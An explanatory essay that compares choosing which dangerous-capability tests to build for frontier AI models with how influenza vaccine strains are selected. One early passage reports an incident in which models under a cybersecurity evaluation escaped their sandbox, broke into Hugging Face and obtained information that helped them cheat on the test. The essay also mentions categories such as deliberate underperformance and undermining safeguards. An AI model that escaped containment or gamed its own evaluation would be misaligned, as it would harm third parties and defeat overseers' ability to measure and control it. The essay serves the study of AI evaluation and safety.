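# Choosing which dangerous capabilities to evaluate before an AI model finishes training

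## What has to be decided before training ends

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, run these tests, as do government institutes and independent research groups. The results help a company decide how tightly to guard a model, whether to release it and sometimes whether to keep training it. Some tests take a few weeks to build, but others take a year or more, and several new frontier models may appear in that time. Evaluators therefore have to choose what the slower tests will measure before they know what the next model will be able to do.

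### From pretraining to release

Developers make a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code, which gives it broad knowledge but little skill at following instructions. Later training improves that skill. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, an automatic check or another model grades each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. Developers also train the model on worked examples and teach it to refuse certain requests. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff then use the model inside the company, often as an agent that runs commands on its own, and finally the company releases it as a paid service or as a file that anyone can download.

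Some risks begin roughly when a model is released, but others begin earlier. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide deployment, so developers can address it close to the release date. Before release, a model that can act on its own might do damage in a supposedly controlled setting, a model that can deceive might undermine its own tests, and a capable state might steal a half-trained model that it finds useful.

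In July 2026, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Testing for abilities of this kind just before release is too late, because a model can do serious damage before then, as happened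 here. Evaluators need a working test during training, at trigger points that the developer has fixed in advance.

### What an evaluation measures

A model can have an impressive skill that endangers nobody. CSIS proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, so evaluators have to specify who would take that route. Advice on growing cells, for example, may help a novice a good deal but hardly help a state laboratory. Whether a skill is dangerous is also a separate question from whether the model behaves as its developers intended, because a model can help a criminal while doing as it is told, and one that disobeys may be too weak to hurt anybody.

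An evaluation consists of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a scoring rule. The Last Ones, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a simulated company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI drew a conclusion only about small and weakly defended systems. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and results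 were still improving at the cap.

AISI reported in May that a newer checkpoint of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A score therefore applies only to the checkpoint, tools and budget that were tested, and it can go out of date without a new product launch.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to try to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change a result completely. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a security benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A success therefore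 proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave up too soon. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper one. That may be a little too strict when evaluators have spent weeks testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, but even then a success is stronger evidence than a failure.

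Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework policy has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems.

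No benchmark measures that directly, so the comparison takes judgment. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it later that month as the company's first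 model at that level (OpenAI, 2026).

### Measuring, forecasting and preparing

Evaluators can measure, though imperfectly, what an existing model can do by running it, but they can only forecast what a future model will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart insist on this distinction, and they doubt that anyone can make such forecasts reliably from tests of current models. Choosing which tests to have ready for the future model is a separate decision, and a forecast is only one of the things that go into it.

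Which tests a developer should start on first depends on how likely each capability is, how long its test takes to build, and how much harm could result without the test. Suppose a developer is almost certain that its next model will write better software exploits. It may have little reason to start on a new test yet, because its staff can collect a fresh set of recent flaws within weeks, as OpenAI's did for Astra. Suppose it also thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model will enable novices to carry out dangerous laboratory work. A convincing test of that takes a year or more to organise and the potential harm is enormous, so the developer needs to start on it now, even though the capability is less likely.

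### Why the choice of tests cannot wait

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluation group. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated benchmarks take days, and that closer assessments of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Either period is therefore long enough to run existing tests, but may be too short to build a demanding new one.

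Experts have to write the tasks, check that they are solvable and decide how to score them. Then someone usually has to establish a human baseline by measuring how well people do on the same tasks, because a model's score means little without one. Having three specialists attempt each of fifty tasks as long as The Last Ones would take 3,000 hours of skilled work before any model had tried them.

Laboratory trials are slower still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of lab work involved in producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the day. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI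 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, so the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. The project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers worked on it. Four new frontier models came out while it ran, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

Even with that much preparation, the designers misjudged the difficulty. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which the ten participants could mostly manage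 their chosen procedure without AI, which left little room for AI to make a difference. The researchers suspect that finding a procedure that is both realistic and hard enough would take an immense amount of trial and error with volunteers. A team that started only after a worrying model had appeared would have no time for this work.

A company could avoid this difficulty by releasing a model based on quick tests and completing the slow ones afterwards. METR proposes something similar, with large trials perhaps twice a year, independent of any product launch, to check whether the quick benchmarks can be trusted. This is sensible for models that a company can still restrict after release, but METR excludes irreversible releases and cases where the stakes between trials are too high. Someone would also still have to choose which trials to prepare.

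Old tests are a poor fallback, because many no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its recently expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost all of them. Phuong (2024) had already said in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's work, that the field lacked tests hard enough that a pass would justify drastic action. AISI had by then started building harder tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, February 2025) described its move from public hacking puzzles to custom-built networks. Fourteen months later, the institute had a network-attack test ready for the first model able to complete it.

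### Two ways to choose badly

A team may have no test ready when a capability arrives, or it may build a test for a capability that does not arrive. The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing, but it is discussing whether to look more closely at an existing model, which takes fairly little work. Building a new test occupies people who could be building another, and METR names skilled staff, more than money, as the main obstacle to further trials. If a team spends a year preparing for the wrong capability, there may therefore be no test for the one that does arrive.

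Wasted effort is also harder to identify than it sounds. Cooling Tower was still unsolved in April 2026 but had become informative by May. The laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, yet the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and it gave later trials a baseline for what novices can do unaided. Whether a test was wasted depends on when it is judged and what else its builders could have done. The decision is which evaluations to start building with limited people and money, before the model's abilities are known, so that usable tests exist by the time the most harmful abilities might appear.

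Influenza vaccine planners have faced a similar decision for decades. Twice a year, the World Health Organization convenes experts to recommend which viruses the next vaccine should target, a process called strain selection. They choose months before the season because manufacturers need that long to produce the doses, and the viruses keep changing in the meantime. During the season, laboratories compare the vaccine viruses with those in circulation, and epidemiologists estimate how much protection people got. AI evaluators have no comparable record of advance choices and how each turned out. They also don't seem to have worked through the comparison with vaccine planning in print, so it remains an argument by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places. Vaccine planners choose among viruses that laboratories have already collected, for a season that comes at roughly the same time every year,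 whereas a new AI capability may have no earlier example to study, and the developer decides when training ends.

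## How influenza vaccine strains are chosen and how often they match

The immune system recognises an influenza virus mainly by hemagglutinin, a protein on the virus's surface. Mutations in hemagglutinin can make existing antibodies bind to it less well. Virologists call the gradual accumulation of these mutations antigenic drift. Two subtypes of influenza A circulate in people, H3N2 and H1N1. Kikawa, Huddleston and colleagues (2026) report in *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* that hemagglutinin changes by three or four amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) a year in H3N2, and by two or three in H1N1. These changes are enough for people to catch influenza A again about every five years.

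Current vaccines have three components, one each for H1N1, H3N2 and influenza B. Planners therefore have to guess which virus should represent each one, but not which of the three will dominate the winter. AI evaluators face a wider choice because they have no short, fixed list of dangerous capabilities with a test reserved for each.

### From patients' swabs to laboratory tests

Strain selection starts with samples from patients, which 152 national influenza centres test all year round, according to *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The centres send representative viruses to five laboratories, in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing, which study human influenza in detail for the World Health Organization (WHO). In an average recent year, clinical laboratories in the US surveillance system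 tested more than 4.2 million specimens. CDC sequenced the full genomes of about 11,800 viruses from the United States and abroad, tested the immune properties of more than 2,400 and prepared more than 70 for possible use in vaccines.

Researchers sequence influenza viruses to identify their mutations and see how they are related. A clade is a group of viruses descended from one common ancestor, and a subclade is a smaller group within it. Comparing thousands of sequences shows which subclades are spreading. Researchers cannot reliably determine from a sequence alone whether antibodies will still recognise the virus, so they also test this, traditionally using ferrets.

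Researchers infect a ferret with a known virus, such as the one in the current vaccine, and collect its serum, the part of the blood that contains antibodies. They then mix the serum with a new virus and red blood cells. The virus's hemagglutinin binds to the cells unless antibodies block it. The researchers dilute the serum step by step, and the highest dilution that still blocks the virus gives the titre. If the serum blocks the vaccine virus at dilutions up to 1 part in 640, but blocks the new virus only up to 1 part in 80, the titre has fallen eightfold. *Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies a virus as low-reacting when the titre falls at least eightfold.

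The method is getting harder to use on H3N2, the subtype for which it is most needed. *Frequent Genetic Mismatch between Vaccine Strains and Circulating Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) notes that over three decades H3N2 viruses have progressively lost the ability to bind to the red blood cells that laboratories commonly use. Laboratories therefore also run neutralisation tests, which measure how well serum stops a virus from infecting living cells.

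### Candidates, meetings and manufacture

To make a vaccine against a worrying virus, manufacturers need a version of it that they can grow in bulk, called a candidate vaccine virus. Many influenza vaccines still come from viruses grown in hens' eggs, and an archived version of CDC's *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine* says that H3N2 viruses often grow poorly there. It also says that some viruses do not appear and spread until late in the season, which makes it hard to prepare a candidate in time.

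According to IZ Summit Partners' slides, *Katz Vaccine Virus Selection update 03 19 2015*, planners at the selection meeting ask whether there are new variants, whether these are spreading, whether current vaccines produce antibodies against them and whether candidate viruses for them are available. If no candidate exists, the committee cannot choose the virus, even if the other answers are alarming. Laboratories therefore make much of the decision in the months before the meeting, when they choose which viruses to prepare.

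CDC alone prepares more than 70 viruses a year for a vaccine with three components, so most of them are never used. Planners accept the extra work because it gives them more viruses to choose from. Evaluators can't choose to test a model for a worrying capability if nobody has built the test, just as planners can't choose a virus that nobody has prepared for vaccine production.

WHO meets in February to discuss vaccines for the northern hemisphere and in September to discuss those for the southern. Directors of the main influenza laboratories and regulatory laboratories review the evidence and recommend specific viruses, and each country then decides which to use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides, and it has traditionally followed WHO. *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that companies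 need at least six months to produce the doses for autumn vaccination.

Published figures for the lead time vary. WHO selects strains six to eight months ahead according to He and colleagues, while Perofsky and Nelson (2020) put the lead time at a year in *The challenges of vaccine strain selection*. The shorter figure roughly covers the time until vaccination begins, but the chosen strains have to match circulating viruses for longer than that. For the winter of 2025–26, WHO announced its recommendation on 28 February 2025. The British season peaked in the second week of December, more than nine months later, and viruses kept circulating into the new year.

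### Measuring how much a vaccine helped

Epidemiologists estimate protection by comparing patients. In the usual design, they take people who sought care for a respiratory illness and test them all for influenza. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative are the controls. An influenza vaccine should do nothing against other infections, so the controls indicate how common vaccination is among people who seek care for this sort of illness. If the vaccine works, it will be less common among the cases. The formula is:

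Vaccine effectiveness (%) = (1 − odds ratio) × 100

The odds ratio is the odds that a case had received the vaccine, divided by the odds that a control had.

*Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues) gives counts for adults who visited emergency departments and urgent care clinics in one large American network. Of 13,548 adults with influenza, 3,511 had received that season's vaccine and 10,037 had not, so the odds of vaccination were 3,511 ÷ 10,037, or 0.350. Of 63,759 controls, 22,380 had received it and 41,379 had not, which gives odds of 0.541. Dividing 0.350 by 0.541 gives an odds ratio of 0.647, and subtracting that from 1 gives an effectiveness of 35%. After adjusting for age, location, date of illness and other factors, the researchers estimated 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 38%.

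An effectiveness of 34% means that vaccination cut the risk of such a visit by about a third. If 60 of every 1,000 unvaccinated adults would visit a clinic because of influenza, about 40 of every 1,000 similar vaccinated adults still would.

A mismatch is a marked antigenic difference between the vaccine virus and the viruses in circulation. Laboratories can detect one without knowing how many people the vaccine protected. A poor match is a reason to expect less protection, but how much less varies a great deal. In the same American data, most influenza B viruses differed from the vaccine's B component, yet the vaccine was 63% effective against clinic visits for influenza B among adults.

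### How often the strains match

H3N2 is the hardest influenza subtype to match. Perofsky and Nelson count six mismatches in the fifteen seasons from 2004–05 to 2018–19, and vaccine effectiveness against H3N2 fell below 10% in some years. They attribute the mismatches to the long manufacturing time and to H3N2's fast, unpredictable evolution.

The record from Hong Kong looks much worse. Chan and colleagues sequenced 502 H3N2 viruses from patients at one hospital between 1996 and 2012 and identified the vaccine strain that each most resembled. Hong Kong has influenza seasons in both summer and winter, so the study covered 34 seasons. The then-current Northern Hemisphere vaccine strain closely matched more than half of the viruses in only 7 seasons, and none of them in 21.

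Part of the gap comes from a stricter definition. Chan and colleagues counted a virus as a mismatch if it most resembled the previous vaccine strain, although the new vaccine might still have protected against it. The summer seasons also came late in the vaccine's life, when the viruses had had more time to change. Chan and colleagues warn against treating the match rate as effectiveness, and cite a study in which the vaccine reduced hospital admissions for H3N2 among Hong Kong children by 37% on average.

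They also found that nine of the eleven H3N2 strains in the northern vaccines had already circulated in Hong Kong for more than a year before WHO first recommended them. Variants there typically lasted about two years, so a vaccine often arrived as its target was dying out. The count includes only strains that WHO eventually chose, so it does not show that WHO should have acted sooner. Other variants that circulated in Hong Kong may never have spread widely, and planners at the time had to tell the two kinds apart.

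He and colleagues used antigenic tests instead of sequences and covered a more recent period. In Chinese surveillance from 2015 to 2025, 96% of H1N1 viruses matched the vaccine strain, but only 59% of H3N2 viruses did. The H3N2 rate also varied widely from year to year without a clear pattern, while the H1N1 rate stayed above 90% in every season when that virus circulated. The same committee, with the same lead time, therefore matched H1N1 very well and H3N2 poorly. A single success rate for choosing in advance would hide this difference, and there is no reason to expect success rates to be more uniform across AI capabilities.

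### Why the vaccine sometimes misses

By early 2003, laboratories had identified a drifted H3N2 virus, A/Fujian/411/2002, but they had no suitable version that manufacturers could grow in eggs. The 2003–04 vaccine therefore kept an older H3N2 strain, and the Fujian virus dominated the season. Better forecasting would have made little difference, since the planners already knew about the virus.

The 2014–15 vaccine matched poorly for another reason. WHO chose the strains in February 2014, a month before drifted H3N2 viruses began to appear in small numbers, so it could not have included them. Those viruses dominated the next winter, but by the time their spread was clear, manufacture was well under way. A later choice might have helped, although choosing later has its own drawbacks.

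In 2016–17 and 2017–18, much of the problem arose during production rather than strain selection. The H3N2 virus that WHO had selected was fairly close to many of those in circulation, but the vaccine version acquired a mutation as it adapted to growing in eggs. The mutation removed a sugar molecule from the virus's hemagglutinin, and antibodies against the altered protein recognised the circulating viruses less well.

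The Chinese figures give some idea of how much growing vaccines in eggs affects the match. He and colleagues compared circulating H3N2 viruses with the reference strains for vaccines grown in eggs and in cell cultures. On average, 48% matched the egg-based strains and 70% matched the cell-based ones. In 2019–20, however, the match rates were 7% and 11%, so the viruses had drifted too far for a change of production method to help much.

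AI evaluators can fail in similar ways. They may foresee a capability but have no workable test for it, or design a test around one route to harm while models become dangerous by another. They may also choose the right capability but distort it while building the test, for instance by cutting a long, messy task into short questions that a computer can grade. This distortion is easy to miss because a review of the original choice would find nothing wrong. These failures also need different remedies. Preparing more candidate vaccine viruses would have helped in 2003, but it would not have prevented the changes caused by growing the virus in eggs in 2016.

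### Subclade K and the winter of 2025–26

A new influenza variant can become dominant within months of the vaccine strains being chosen, as happened in the most recent complete season. In February 2025, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines for use in the 2025-2026 northern hemisphere season* specified an H3N2 component from a subclade called J.2. CDC identified a new descendant of J.2, subclade K, in June, about four months later. *Assessment of human immunity to A/H3N2 influenza subclade K during 2025 emergence* (Harvey, Welsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that subclade K had seven more mutations in its hemagglutinin than J.2. Subclade K made up 30% of H3N2 sequences worldwide by September and more than 90% by November.

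WHO met again in September to choose the southern vaccine for 2026. The committee updated the H3N2 component to J.2.4, the subclade from which K had descended, but K made that choice outdated within months. Although K had been known for three months when the committee met, Danuta Skowronski, an influenza researcher at the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control, told CIDRAP that it had appeared too recently for the southern vaccine as well. WHO added K in February 2026, for vaccines that people would receive that autumn. The first routine vaccine aimed at K therefore came more than a year after the subclade was first identified.

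In the United States, H3N2 made up 88% of the influenza A viruses that laboratories had subtyped. Maloney and colleagues give two figures for subclade K's share of H3N2 and do not explain the difference. Subclade K made up 93% of the samples that laboratories had genetically characterised during the American season, and 83% (474 of 572) of the viruses that CDC itself had characterised by 18 February 2026. It was dominant on either count, and its antigens differed from those of the vaccine virus.

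The vaccine still helped. Among children and adolescents, interim effectiveness was 38% to 41% against outpatient visits for influenza and 41% against hospital admission. Among adults, it was 22% to 34% against outpatient visits and 30% against hospital admission. These figures are lower than those for other recent American seasons, but well above what some researchers had feared.

These effectiveness estimates are also less precise than the ranges suggest. The range for children comes from two monitoring networks and leaves out a third, whose estimate of 14% was not statistically significant (confidence interval −20% to 39%). There is even less evidence on H3N2 specifically, because the largest network, which supplied 95% of the patients, did not record influenza A subtypes. A smaller network did, and estimated 11% effectiveness against H3N2 outpatient visits among adults (confidence interval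 −18% to 33%). Most influenza that winter was H3N2, so the overall figures are a reasonable guide, but they do not directly measure protection against subclade K.

CIDRAP's *Estimated effectiveness of this season's flu vaccine against medically attended illness* reports that Canadian researchers' interim estimate of effectiveness against subclade K was 37%, even though 91% of H3N2 viruses were mismatched to the vaccine. The researchers also noted an extra mutation in the egg-grown vaccine virus, so drift was probably not the only source of mismatch. Of the eight earlier mid-season estimates for H3N2 that the same network had produced since 2012–13, two were below 20%, three were between 40% and 45%, and three were between 54% and 62%, so 37% is in the low to middle part of the range. The vaccine was 31% effective against H1N1, although all but one of the 53 H1N1 viruses that the laboratory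 tested matched it. The H1N1 estimate has a wide margin of error, but it is another reason not to infer protection from a match alone.

End-of-season figures from Britain are broadly similar for adults and higher for children. *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026) reports vaccine effectiveness of 21% to 34% in adults and 51% to 68% in children, across visits to family doctors and hospital admissions. Influenza activity began earlier than in the previous winter but was lower overall. In England, influenza accounted for an estimated 3,798 excess deaths, compared with 9,740 the year before, and modellers estimated that vaccination prevented about 7,100 deaths.

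Vaccine effectiveness measures how much more protection vaccinated people have than unvaccinated people. If almost everyone has some immunity from past infections, there can be few deaths even when the vaccine adds little protection, so a mild season does not by itself show that the vaccine worked well. This is one plausible explanation for why the British winter had few deaths despite the vaccine's modest effectiveness in adults.

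### What ferrets and people revealed

The ferret tests had pointed to a much worse outcome. Harvey and colleagues found that serum from infected ferrets had titres about eight times lower against subclade K than against the vaccine strains, which they describe as on the threshold for updating the vaccine. Ruth Harvey, who led the work at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said in Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* that it had been reasonable to expect low vaccine effectiveness and possibly many cases.

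Her team also tested blood from 243 people aged 1 to 105 in Britain and Norway. Many who had not yet received the new vaccine had antibodies that reacted to subclade K, and the researchers found no age group with a marked gap in immunity. Twenty-five British adults gave blood before and after vaccination, and most had antibody titres above 40 afterwards against every H3N2 virus in the study, including subclade K. Researchers conventionally associate a titre of 40 with a 50% reduction in the risk of infection.

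This is probably because the ferrets had been exposed to only one influenza virus. People have usually been exposed to influenza many times by the age of 20, and the resulting antibodies may recognise parts of a new virus that a ferret's do not. *Population immunity, post-vaccine and post-infection antibody responses to influenza A (H3N2)* (Cheng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in Hong Kong, where human serum with high titres against J.2 also reacted strongly to subclade K.

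Other human studies were less reassuring. *Cross-sectional study on protective antibodies against influenza A virus subtypes* covered 882 blood samples taken in Portugal in August 2025. Only 14.8% had a titre of at least 40 against subclade K, compared with 61.8% against a J.2 virus. *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1* reports weaker responses to subclade K among Finnish healthcare workers. Kikawa and colleagues tested 302 serum samples from several countries and found the lowest titres against subclade K viruses. The decline was clearer in children from Seattle than in adults.

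These results conflict less than they seem to. The average titre in Portugal was about 50 against J.2 and 14 against subclade K, a roughly 3.5-fold fall. Other studies that Kikawa and colleagues cite found a fall of about twofold. Human antibodies were therefore less effective against subclade K, but the fall was smaller than the eightfold fall in ferrets. The Portuguese percentages look so stark because even a moderate fall can push many people below a fixed cut-off such as 40. The more optimistic British and Norwegian results are also limited, because only 46 participants had received the 2025–26 vaccine, none of them children, and the researchers lacked full vaccination histories.

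Testing human serum could become a routine part of choosing vaccine strains. Testing large numbers of samples used to be slow, but laboratories automated much of the work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kikawa and colleagues selected their viruses in November 2025 and designed their study to produce results before WHO's February 2026 meeting. Harvey and colleagues recommend using such data alongside ferret tests, which still give a useful worst case.

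Planners use ferret tests as a proxy for protection in people, and they learned how inaccurate the proxy had been because epidemiologists measured protection in patients that same winter. Many AI evaluations are also proxies, such as a simulated network without defenders or a written test of laboratory knowledge. Evaluators can compare one test with another, but they seldom have a regular measurement of real-world harm to check either against. They may therefore not find out whether a worrying score overstated or understated the danger.

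### The season now under way

The 2026–27 vaccine includes subclade K, but the circulating viruses have changed again. The UK Health Security Agency's *Are we seeing an early flu season?* (2026) reported in October that H1N1 and H3N2 were both circulating in England, and that this time H1N1 had drifted from the vaccine strain. H1N1 has the better record of matching the vaccine, so a subtype's past matches don't guarantee that the next strain chosen will match.

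There had been some warning of this drift. For the northern vaccine, WHO selected A/Missouri/11/2025, an H1N1 virus from subclade D.3.1 that it had also recommended for the southern vaccine in September 2025. By early 2026 a descendant of that subclade, D.3.1.1, had become dominant among H1N1 viruses, and Kikawa and colleagues found that human serum neutralised it less well than D.3.1. UKHSA does not name the drifted group, so it may or may not be D.3.1.1.

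Flu activity has risen early in both England and the United States. In England, levels in September were higher than in the same month of the previous four years, though still low overall. *Did flu season start early in America?* (Mackay, 2026) reports that American cases began to rise in August, about two months earlier than usual. By the end of October, CDC had estimated at least a million illnesses and 900 deaths, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *CDC reports increasing early-season influenza activity and at least 900 deaths nationwide* (2026). CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) reports that activity was still increasing nationally in the week ending 21 November. UKHSA said in October that it was too early to know whether the drifted H1N1 virus would spread widely in Britain, or how well the vaccine would protect against it.

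## Listing the capabilities that might need a test

Before evaluators decide which tests to build, they need a list of capabilities that might need one. They usually have to start from a harm and work back to the abilities that would make it more likely. Influenza planners, by contrast, get their candidate viruses from patient swabs, in which laboratories keep finding new variants.

### From a harm to a task

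A threat model is a step-by-step account of how someone, or the AI model itself, could cause a given harm. For example, a small criminal group might want to shut down a regional water company and demand a ransom. It would have to get into the company's office network, move undetected from there to the computers that control the pumps, and cause an outage that engineers can't quickly reverse.

Evaluators then ask what stops such groups today. Getting in may be fairly easy, because criminals already trade stolen passwords. Reaching the control systems unnoticed takes skilled people, who are scarce. In an invented example, the group has a 90% chance of getting in, a 2% chance of then reaching the control systems, and a 30% chance of causing a long outage once there. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.54%. A model that made entry certain would raise that only to 0.6%, while one that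 raised the chance of reaching the control systems to 40% would raise it to 10.8%, twenty times the original figure. Testing only whether a model helps the group break in would therefore miss most of the danger.

The step that few attackers can manage needs a test only if a model could supply what they lack. A model could plausibly supply expertise and long hours at a keyboard, but not a bribed employee. The evaluators can then build a simulated company network with pump controls, alarms and active defenders. The model starts with a foothold in the network because attackers can already get one easily. It passes if it reaches the controls before the defenders remove it, on a budget that a small gang could afford. For a threat model about a state's hacking unit, the budget would be larger, and a pass at this level would tell the evaluators little because the state can already do as much.

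Developers write some of their thresholds in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns expertise that a well-funded team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

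A test of one step can't replace a test of another. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well its safeguards held up under persistent pressure, and how usable its answers were once it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their safeguards, and the correlations between the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. *FUSE* counts weak safeguards as part of a dangerous capability, whereas most evaluators treat them separately. It leaves out long autonomous tasks and physical work, so a reassuring profile would be little evidence about the water company.

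### Stating what a test assumes

A developer that cites a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety is relying on several assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. The paper lists three for an existing model: that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model unable to do the test task could not do the dangerous one either, and that evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. It lists seven for future models, including that evaluators have foreseen the routes to harm open to the next generation, are tracking everything that improves models, and can forecast accurately from their tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should stop a developer from continuing if it can't justify its assumptions.

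Failing a test is reassuring only if the tested ability is necessary for the harm. A model that cannot cross the simulated network might still help the gang by writing a convincing message to an engineer who has access to the pumps, so its failure on the network proves very little. Passing is alarming only if the tested ability, together with what the attacker already has, is roughly enough to cause the harm, and crossing a simulated network without defenders doesn't establish that.

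Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions for misuse, because evaluators with enough expertise could find the routes that criminals would find. They see no way to justify them for models acting on their own, which might notice routes that no human has considered.

Taken literally, Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would halt much of frontier development now, since they believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. It also sets a very high standard for high-risk systems, although a test that sometimes misses a dangerous model can still be informative. Suppose evaluators estimate a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would always fail their test while a dangerous one would fail 10% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4%. If dangerous models failed half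 the time, it would drop only to 11%. The test is useful in both cases, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can be useful even when their assumptions are shaky. But someone who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell whether the remaining risk is 2% or 11%, which is a good reason to make developers state that rate.

The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for an automatic halt. Disclosure has a limit too, because nobody can estimate the miss rate for a route to harm that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) at least makes the problem explicit. Its analysis of misaligned models includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim that the company has to argue for, and the listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale. Stating the claim makes it easier for outsiders to dispute.

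### The lists in force

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, specifies four risks in Appendix 1.4. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must assess all four and look for other risks their models might pose.

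Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and, according to Anthropic (2026), was still current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The third concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the fourth concerns automated research and development.

OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has five "research categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on evaluations, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but OpenAI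 still used its Critical threshold to classify Astra in September.

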